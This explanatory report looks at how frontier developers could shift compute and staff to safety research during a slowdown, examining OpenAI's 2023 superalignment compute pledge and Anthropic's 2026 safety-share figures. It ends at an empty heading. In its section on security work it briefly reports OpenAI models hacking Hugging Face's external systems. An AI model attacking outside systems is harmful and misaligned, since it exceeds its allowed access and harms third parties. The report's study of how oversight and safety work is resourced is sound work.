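# Moving compute and staff from capability work to safety work during an AI slowdown

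## What a developer can move when frontier training slows

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Training takes compute (specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them) and researchers, who increasingly work alongside AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long, multi-step tasks. In 2026 people inside these companies began to argue publicly for slowing the work down. Over 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter on the subject, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft regulations from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slower progress could give safety work an extra year or two.

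A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of capability research, the work that makes models stronger. A pause is a slowdown in which some stated activity stops. A slowdown allows more time for safety research, but people still have to do that research, mostly on chips recently used for other work. How many chips and people a slowdown could free for safety research depends on which activity stops and on who else wants them.

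### What the compute does

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a regulated developer, sorts compute into three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means inference, which is running a model after it has been trained. Safety research covers alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

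Capability research includes much more than the large training run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, and whole models that the company never releases as work that comes before that run. They estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year. The error bars are wide because the estimates convert the number of arithmetic operations in each training run to chip-hours and then to dollars, using assumed chip efficiency and rental prices. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic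 performed than of the spending.

Even so, a developer that cancels one celebrated run may leave most of its research compute exactly where it was.

### Chips, agents and people

A developer can move three things: its compute, its human staff and its automated researchers. Automated researchers are AI agents that propose, run and interpret experiments with limited human direction.

None of these resources is much use alone. An automated researcher is a model running on chips, so it needs compute for inference and much more for its experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of AI development, projects that a leading company in 2027 would spend 5 to 10 percent of its compute on running its AI researchers and 35 percent on their experiments. Nobody has measured this ratio, but if the projection is anywhere near right, each chip that runs an agent requires between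 three and seven more for the agent's experiments.

Safety research on a small problem can cost little. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The agents proposed their own hypotheses but did not choose the problem.

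People still choose the research questions and decide whether to believe the answers. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company said that its model, Claude, was fully autonomous in none of the work it measured. A developer that doubled the number of agents on alignment without adding alignment researchers might mostly get a longer queue of unread results. Conversely, a capability researcher who moves to a safety team that has no chips available can do little besides theory.

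A developer can move compute and AI agents to safety work faster than it can move staff. A scheduler can reassign a block of chips in about a day, and an agent needs only new instructions, but a person may need months to learn a new field.

### What each kind of slowdown frees

Suppose a developer uses 30 percent of its monthly chip-hours to serve customers, 25 percent for large training runs, 40 percent for experiments and internal agents, and 5 percent for safety research. Safety research then gets about 7 percent of research compute, which excludes the chip-hours used to serve customers.

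If the large runs stop, they free at most 25 units. Safety research could grow from 5 units to 30, a sixfold rise, but only if nothing else took any of the 25. And 25 is generous. If final runs took the fractions of research compute that Denain and Wu estimate, they would account for only 7 to 16 of this developer's 70 research units. (The ledger's large runs would include big models that never reach the public, which those estimates leave out, so the true figure for some developer could be higher.)

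Other slowdowns cut different uses of compute. To compare them, suppose also that 30 of the 40 units for experiments and agents go to experiments that train a model, and 10 go to running the agents.

| What stops | Units freed | Effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| All large training runs | 25 | Could grow to 30 units |
| All training | 55, plus any training within safety research | Only work on existing models can continue |
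| Tool-using inference of the strongest models inside the company | 10 | Loses its best automated researchers |
| Research compute above a cap of 40, safety included | 30 | Can grow only by displacing capability research |
| Capability research above a cap of 40, safety exempt | 25 | Could grow to 30 units |
| Use of the newest models in capability research | None directly | Could gain the strongest agents, if exempt |

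Stopping all training frees the most chips for safety work but also does the most damage to that work. Much alignment research consists of training a model in a new way and seeing how it behaves, which a ban without exceptions would forbid. Interpretability and testing could continue because both can use finished models. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause goes further, allowing developers to use compute only to serve outside customers and requiring them to leave the rest idle. The project acknowledges that companies could still generate training data for later use and that their staff would keep finding ways to make inference more efficient. Gan compares this with a pause in which the freed research compute goes to safety. In his scenario, half of all compute starts in capability research and 5 percent in safety research, so safety's share would rise to 55 percent by calculation, though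 no developer has made this shift.

Tool use means that a model runs code or operates other software, while a plain chatbot only writes text. Agents depend on tool use. A developer that switches it off for its strongest models frees few chips and loses a great deal of labor, and any experiments those agents were running stall. Anthropic reports that AI collaborated with its staff on more than 90 percent of research work in August 2026. Older models could do some of the lost work.

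Under a cap, what a developer can move to safety depends almost entirely on whether safety research counts toward the limit. If it does, the 30 freed units have to leave research altogether. If it is exempt, they can in principle go to safety, but somebody then has to enforce the boundary between safety and capability research.

The last row of the table comes from another AI Futures Project proposal, under which developers could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. Capability teams would keep their chips but get less out of them, and the resource freed would be the newest model's labor. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these if they made the rule too easy to game.

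The ledger holds the total fixed, which is unrealistic in an important way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. At that rate, a developer with 100 units would have about 130 after three months. During a pause, it could give safety research a large increase by assigning it the new chips, without taking any from other work. Safety's share could also shrink without any cuts if the new chips went elsewhere.

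### Who else wants the freed compute

Customers have the strongest claim on freed compute because they pay for it. Anthropic said customer demand exceeded its compute in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That spending includes research compute, so an extra chip serving waiting customers probably earns more than the average, while one used for alignment research earns nothing directly.

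Some advocates of a slowdown would accept the freed compute going to customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should push compute and talent toward either spreading existing capabilities through inference and new applications, or research that makes further automation safer. A developer could fully satisfy that proposal without moving any compute or staff to safety research.

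Monitoring is another use for compute, and it is hard to classify. Anthropic says it screens every action its internal agents take before the action goes ahead, which came to more than a billion decisions in August 2026. When a model does the screening, each check uses inference compute. The AI Futures Project counts this kind of ongoing protection as a use of safety compute. It surely makes a developer safer, but using compute to check agents' actions doesn't help anyone learn how to align the next model.

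When a large run stops, the capability teams that were preparing its successor still have ideas to test, and 25 spare units would let them test many more. An outsider would have trouble noticing this, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work.

Some of the freed compute may go unused. NVIDIA, which has an interest in the claim because it sells the chips, notes that separate training clusters sit idle between runs. A sudden pause would probably also leave them idle for a while. A developer that expects to resume training in two weeks has reason to keep the cluster ready, and few safety teams have experiments that need thousands of chips and can start immediately.

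### Whether training chips can do other work

The chips used for training can, for the most part, also run inference for customers. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads," spread over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The difficulty is that training and inference place different demands on the cluster around the chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so they need very fast links between them, and one slow chip holds up the rest. Customers' requests are largely independent of one another, so an inference cluster can use a mixture of hardware, but it has to answer quickly and handle the busiest hour of the day. NVIDIA's *What should an ML team consider when transitioning from large-scale GPU training* (2026) tells customers to expect changes in hardware configuration and software when they switch.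 The gap is narrower than it used to be, because reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, consists largely of inference.

One very large cluster has already been repurposed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 near Memphis in 2024, and in May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use the cluster's more than 220,000 Nvidia chips to serve Claude subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). xAI advertises the cluster for both training and inference, but Tom's Hardware reports that its mix of chip types made it too inefficient to train xAI's own models. Either way, it can run inference. Safety research may well be easier to serve than the public, because a researcher testing a finished model can wait a minute for a reply.

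The chips also stay available during a pause because the developer has already promised to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic's confidential prospectus set out at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade, and about 80 percent of it was non-cancelable or due whether or not the company used the capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it agreed to, it pays Google the difference. A few deals are more flexible, such as its contract for Musk's chips, which it can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But a pause of a few weeks would save almost nothing on compute.

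Anthropic must pay for its contracted compute whether or not it uses it, so safety research could have the chips that a pause frees at almost no extra cash cost. But the size of that fixed bill also gives the company a strong reason to sell the freed compute to customers. Those customers can mostly reduce their usage or leave at short notice, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that demand falls short and Anthropic pays for idle computers. Safety research could then use them with almost no loss of sales, but the company would have much less money to pay researchers.

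### Security work and alignment research

Security work protects systems, networks and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy). Companies often announce security and safety work together, and after an incident security is likely to get chips and staff first.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how security work differs from alignment work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the outside systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A security engineer would respond by sealing the test environment, revoking passwords and fixing the vulnerability. An alignment researcher would want to know why the models attacked another company and how to train one that would not. The engineer's work contains a badly behaved model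 but does not change it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a similar distinction by listing cyber risk separately from the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The distinction changes the totals. Suppose the large runs in the ledger stop, and of the 25 freed units, 10 go to customers, 5 to monitoring, 5 to security work and 5 to safety research. Safety research would double to 10 percent of all compute, well short of the sixfold rise that the pause made possible. The developer could still truthfully announce that a fifth of its compute now goes to safety and security, by counting monitoring and security work along with safety research.

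## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, while it was not slowing anything down, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and it set up a team to lead the work. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to a fifth. OpenAI says it has kept to the commitment. Both claims could be true, because plausible readings of the promise differ by a factor of fifteen in how much compute they require.

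### The announcement

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike state the pledge twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They first write that OpenAI is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." They later describe the commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solve the alignment of superintelligence, hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability.

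Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, led the new Superalignment team. Most of the previous alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount."

"Secured to date" is an unusual way to measure compute. A company secures compute by buying chips or by signing a contract to rent them, sometimes before they are installed. OpenAI gave no figure in chips, chip-hours or dollars, so outsiders could not calculate what a fifth came to. Many accounts of the pledge left out the phrase. According to a South China Morning Post headline, the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month,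 wrote that the company would give 20 percent of its compute to the Superalignment team. That version is larger than the original pledge because it has no cutoff date, but narrower because it gives all of that compute to one team.

Sutskever and Leike had not reserved the compute for their own team. They called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected many other teams to contribute, including teams that would scale up new methods and deploy them. But they also distinguished the team's work from OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with problems such as misuse, disinformation and bias. OpenAI later relied on the passage about many teams and said less about the distinction from ordinary product safety.

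### Why alignment would need so much compute

At the time, OpenAI aligned its models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than the raters.

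OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Leike argued in an interview later in 2023 that people only needed to align the next generation of models, which was much easier than working out how to align a superintelligence directly, and that those models could then help align the generation after.

The plan had three stages. The team would first develop a training method that still worked on tasks too hard for people to judge. To do this, it would have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems and study how a model applies what it learned on supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would then automatically search the resulting model for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking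 whether its methods caught them.

All of this takes a lot of compute, particularly training models that are meant to fail. But the plan would use by far the most compute at the end, when the company runs the automated researcher at scale. Nobody had such a system in 2023, and the automated researchers that developers have tried since do only part of the job. A sensible schedule for this plan would therefore use little compute at first and more later, which helps OpenAI's case somewhat.

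OpenAI gave itself four years to find a solution and said that success was not guaranteed. In a footnote, it said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. The scientific goal therefore had an outside test, at least in principle, but the compute pledge did not.

### How the team asked for chips

The fullest account of what happened next is Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got the promised compute. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

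According to these sources, OpenAI allocated compute through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. The Superalignment team, like other teams, received its share through this budget, and that share was far below 20 percent. Between budget meetings, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's applications. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati commented to Kahn.

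If OpenAI had set aside a block of chips for the team in July 2023, the team would not have needed to apply for flex compute until it had used up that block. On this account, the public promise did not change the internal budget that the team could rely on.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

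The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after that, while another said the problems were there from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if a bad situation became worse. Problems that began in November would suggest that the team lost out because its leader had fallen from favor, whereas problems that began in July would suggest that OpenAI had never arranged to deliver the compute it had just pledged.

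Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing inside the company to argue successfully for its compute. If so, the four-year commitment was fragile because it depended on one executive.

### The resignations of May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike then wrote in public posts that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute," that the research was getting harder and harder to do, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI told the remaining members of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company.

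At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly. He later founded the AI Futures Project.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make far more powerful ones safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. This is a reasonable approach, because researchers can check claims about existing models, and many ideas about superintelligence from 2023 may turn out to be wrong. But OpenAI had promised the compute to a different program,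 and Altman and Brockman did not say what share the new one would get.

The departures continued after Superalignment ended. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on its AGI readiness team, and left in 2024 after the company disbanded that team too. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match a person at any intellectual task.) She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization." Campbell is a stronger witness than most because she spoke under her own name and in court, but her reported testimony is about the company's priorities and includes no compute figures.

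### The answer to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a list of twelve questions. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

The senators asked OpenAI for a percentage only if its answer was no, so it could answer yes without giving a number.

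Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI would keep the promise, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He said OpenAI had pledged to use at least a fifth of the compute it had or had contracted for in July 2023 for AI safety over several years. The commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company," he wrote, and not just to one team. In that passage, he did not state how much of the compute OpenAI had used so far or when it would use the rest. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* included a post in which Altman repeated the commitment of "at least 20%" for safety efforts across the entire company.

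The wording had changed several times in thirteen months:

| Who and when | A fifth of what | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date, over four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| US Senate, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research |
| Kwon, July 2024 | At least a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023, over several years | Safety work across the company |
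| Altman, August 2024 | At least a fifth of computing resources | Safety work across the company |

Kwon was right that the commitment had never belonged to a single team. The full 2023 announcement showed this, although most people took the compute to be for Superalignment. His broader description of the compute's purpose is harder to defend. Sutskever and Leike had promised it to superintelligence alignment, which they treated as separate from the safety of current products. A year later OpenAI described the purpose as AI safety in general, which could include work it would have had to do anyway, such as testing ChatGPT for harmful answers. The senators had made this change easier by using the phrase "AI safety" in their question.

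### How much compute a fifth could be

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. These amounts differ greatly, and growth in OpenAI's compute makes the differences larger.

This example assumes that OpenAI has C chips in the first year and that its fleet doubles every year. Running C chips for a year gives C chip-years of compute, so the fleet supplies C, 2C, 4C and 8C chip-years over the four years, or 15C in total.

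| What OpenAI gives | Total over four years | Share of first year's compute | Share of fourth year's compute | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the whole fleet, every year | 3C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the first-year fleet, every year | 0.8C | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 percent of the first-year fleet, every year | 0.2C | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

A newspaper reader in 2023 would probably have understood the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's whole fleet. The announcement's wording supports this reading least, because "secured to date" seems to exclude whatever OpenAI bought later. If the pledge covered a fifth of the chips on hand in 2023, kept available for four years, alignment would get 0.8C, or 5.3 percent of all the compute OpenAI runs in the period. If it meant a fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years, alignment would get the smallest amount,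 0.2C, or 1.3 percent. The announcement does not make clear which of these two smaller amounts OpenAI meant.

A late start shrinks the burden further. Suppose OpenAI owes 0.2C in all and gives 1 percent of C in each of the first three years. The remaining 0.17C would be about 2 percent of its fleet in the fourth year. If it gave nothing until the fourth year, it could meet the whole obligation by devoting all its chips to it for nine days. The 0.8C version would take about five weeks.

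These results depend heavily on the growth rate. With no growth, a fifth of the first-year fleet stays a fifth of the total. If the fleet triples every year, as OpenAI's power capacity roughly did in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, the four-year total is 40C. A fifth of the first-year fleet is then 2 percent of the total, and 5 percent of the first-year fleet is half a percent.

The pledge would be larger if OpenAI had also signed contracts for the second year's expansion by July 2023. It would then have secured C for the first year and 2C for each of the next three, or 7C in total. A fifth of that is 1.4C, about 9 percent of the 15C it would have over the four years if its compute doubled each year. OpenAI never said which contracts counted toward the compute it had secured.

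All these figures are shares of total compute. In the earlier ledger, where customers use 30 of a developer's 100 units, 20 units for safety research would be 29 percent of the 70 units left for research.

### Weighing the accounts of delivery

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the Superalignment team's share of compute in an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman and OpenAI. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, summarizes their finding as around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. The article draws on interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents, but Tech Brew does not attribute the figure to any named person or document. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, judged in *OpenAI #16* that the article was mostly fair, although he thought its framing often made things look suspicious. He was assessing the article as a whole, so his judgment does not separately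 support the compute figure.

The team's share of computing power may have been smaller than 1 to 2 percent because its chips were older. If that figure counts chips, and each old chip had a third of the computing power of a new one, the team had about 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the computing power in an otherwise new fleet. The one-third ratio is an assumption, though successive generations of AI chips have differed by about that much.

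Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity they had already earned. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back that equity if they criticized the company. (Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork.) So their anonymity is not suspicious in itself. They may still have had a grievance, and some may also have spoken to the New Yorker two years later, in which case the second article does not independently confirm the first.

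Even so, the evidence that the team was short of compute is fairly strong. About half a dozen people agreed on this, though they disagreed about other things. Leike said much the same under his own name, risking his equity, but gave no number. OpenAI has not produced a figure that contradicts them. It told the senators that the compute was never for one team, which does not address whether this team was short of it.

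A share of 1 to 2 percent is below every even schedule in the table above, the smallest of which would have given alignment 5 percent of the fleet in the first year. If the New Yorker's number is right, and the Superalignment team did most of OpenAI's work on superintelligence alignment, the company could have kept its promise only by delivering most of the compute later. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

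None of this proves that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The four years run until July 2027. The team's members moved to other groups, where some may have continued their alignment work, and other groups may have been using compute for alignment all along. OpenAI has far more chips than it did in 2023, so it could easily have used 0.2C or even 0.8C on alignment by now without anyone outside noticing. It doesn't appear to have published how much it has used.

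Managers refused the team's requests for compute even though its total budget was nowhere near the promised level. A slow start also has a practical defense, since a team of 25 people would have had trouble using a fifth of OpenAI's chips well in its first months, before it had tested its methods at small scale. But that would be a reason for the team to ask for little, and it does not explain why managers refused what the team did ask for.

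OpenAI's more recent statements do little to clarify the pledge. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects," according to Tech Brew. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is separate from the 20 percent pledged in 2023. Monitoring would not have counted toward superintelligence alignment as Sutskever and Leike described it, though it arguably would count under Kwon's phrase, "safety efforts happening across our company."

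### What a firmer promise would have needed

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute over how much compute it had promised by stating a number of chip-hours or by saying "a fifth of all the compute we run each year." A fixed quantity is easier to plan for and harder to inflate, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. The amount set by a percentage grows with the company, but no one can check it until the company discloses its total. Anthropic has since published a safety share for its own compute, which gives outsiders a specific figure to debate.

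A schedule would have mattered even more to the researchers. They had a four-year goal and a budget that could change every quarter, so they could not know whether they would have chips for a large experiment when it was due to start. Yearly minimums of compute, rising as the automated researcher came closer, would have suited the research plan and let the team see in its first year whether OpenAI was falling behind on the pledge.

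According to Kahn, the executives who refused the team's requests were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research. This is a normal arrangement, since somebody has to choose between projects, but it meant that Sutskever and Leike led the effort without controlling its main resource, compute. OpenAI could have given them a block of compute to manage and let other teams borrow whatever they left idle. Managers would then have had to justify taking compute away from alignment, instead of the alignment team having to justify getting any.

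Defining which work counts is the hardest part of writing such a pledge. A narrow definition, covering only research on systems smarter than people, would exclude useful experiments on today's models, which Sutskever and Leike themselves planned to use to study the problem. A broad definition lets a company relabel its existing work as safety work. OpenAI moved from a fairly narrow definition to a very broad one within about a year, and because it had never said which projects counted, nobody could say that a particular project didn't.

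Nobody outside the company could inspect the records, so Kahn had to rely on people who were risking their equity, and the senators had to rely on a letter. An auditor with access to the quarterly compute budgets could probably have answered the senators' question in a week, but would still have needed a definition of safety work and a denominator for the 20 percent.

### A promise made while the company was growing

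OpenAI made this pledge while it was scaling up, and the Superalignment team was asking for chips that customers and capability researchers also wanted. No training run had stopped to free them, so the case is limited evidence about what would happen in a slowdown. A developer that has just halted a large run can give idle chips to safety researchers with little immediate loss to other work. OpenAI was in something like that position in August 2026, when, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), it paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety.

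But growth should have made the 2023 pledge easier to keep. Under the illustrative doubling, OpenAI adds C chips in the second year. A fifth of the original fleet is 0.2C, so a fifth of that year's new chips would have met that version of the pledge without taking existing chips from other teams. The version that gives alignment 5 percent of the original fleet would have needed a twentieth of the new chips. If Kahn's sources are right, the team still could not get extra chips when it asked, because the people who set the budget ranked other work higher. A pause frees chips, but the same people would normally decide who gets them.

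## How compute is divided today: Anthropic's 2026 figures

Two years after the senators asked OpenAI for a percentage, Anthropic published one for itself. In a sample week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work. In late October, its public filing for a stock market listing also reported its spending on chips. The two sets of figures cover different periods and measure different things, but together they are a starting point for estimating how much a shift to safety research would take from other work.

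### The sample week in July

Anthropic released the 6 percent figure on September 17, a few days after Amodei called for slower frontier development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company allocates its compute. For the compute measurement, Anthropic calculated the share of its research compute that went to safety during the week of July 13 to 20. That category includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

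A lot of research serves both safety and capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably probably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic counted work that advanced both equally as capability work and called its figures conservative for that reason, Soni reported for Reuters.

How conservative the figures are depends on how much of the research is mixed. If a tenth of research compute went to work that served safety and capabilities equally, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent. But the rule only covers projects that serve both equally. Somebody still has to decide whether other projects lean toward safety, and one that leans only slightly toward it presumably counts as safety in full. So the published share could also be too high.

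Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also count doubtful cases as capability research. Their definition is meant for limiting such research, and they would rather include some harmless work than let real capability research escape the limit. They want the definition to hold up even when companies reframe their activities to avoid the label. Anthropic was under no such limit in July and had little to gain from relabelling its work except a more favourable headline.

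Some coverage described the figure too broadly. Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring." The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Monitoring and alignment research are also separate uses of compute.

A single week may not be typical. Suppose a large training run used 30 percent of research compute that week, then ended and was not replaced. Safety research would then have 6 of the remaining 70 units, or 8.6 percent, with no added compute. This matters for interpreting any figure a developer publishes during a pause, because halting capability work raises the safety share by itself.

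### What the 12 percent measures

Anthropic published a second percentage for the same week, 12 percent, and press reports disagree about what it measures. Soni reports that the safety share rose to 12 percent "for research carried out by AI itself." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work.

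Soni's reading is very probably right. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, gives the figure as the share of compute for "AI-driven" research that went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the same account, and Ghaffary's range of 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research" makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. Only EconoTimes reads the figure differently, in a short article published more than five weeks after the release. The arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, though, because Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August by a separate measure, and that work could easily have used 12 percent of the compute.

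On Soni's reading, the two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most half of all research compute. If it used more, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would exceed the 6 percent of all research compute that safety received in total. If it used a quarter, AI-driven safety research would account for 3 percent of all research compute. The other 3 percent would come from the remaining three quarters, so safety's share there would be only 4 percent.

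It is unclear why the safety share is higher in AI-driven research. One possible explanation is that large training runs, which are nearly all capability research, count as human-led work. Excluding them would raise the safety share of the remaining research, even if Anthropic's agents had no particular leaning toward safety.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed controlling the pace of development by reserving some compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. If 12 percent of the agents' compute goes to safety, a uniform cut to the agents would remove twice as much safety research per chip cut as a uniform cut to all research. A limit on agents would partly defeat its purpose unless it exempted safety work.

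### What the share filing adds

Anthropic made its registration statement public in late October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports from the filing that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The filing also gives the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware subtracted that cost and its upper estimate for free access to Claude from the total, and treated the remainder as training, research and internal use.

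| Compute and infrastructure cost | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers therefore accounted for at most 27 percent of the cost. This figure is an upper bound, presumably because the cost of serving them includes things besides compute. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent, up from about 51 percent a year earlier.

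These figures suggest that customers don't always have the strongest claim on spare chips. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve throughout the period, yet its research spending grew about fivefold while its spending on paying customers little more than doubled. This is partly because Claude became cheaper to run, but the company also seems to have protected its research on purpose. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, chief financial officer Krishna Rao said in an interview that Anthropic always keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when customers suffer for it. This secondhand summary of a podcast is weaker evidence than the accounts, but it is consistent with them. A minimum of this kind keeps compute available for research but doesn't prevent capability research from taking safety research's share.

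The filing has no line for safety, and Anthropic does not explain in it how it decides the split of compute between training, research and serving. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the filing at 335 pages, but many of the financial figures are blank. Companies usually fill these in with an amendment before setting a share price. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, expected the next amendment to add third-quarter results, which would include the July sample week.

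Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators in, but it wants the whole industry to slow down together if the frontier is slowed. Anthropic had written in September that it would expect its published numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace. These statements give little reason to expect the 6 percent to change much without an agreement.

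### Why the figures do not combine neatly

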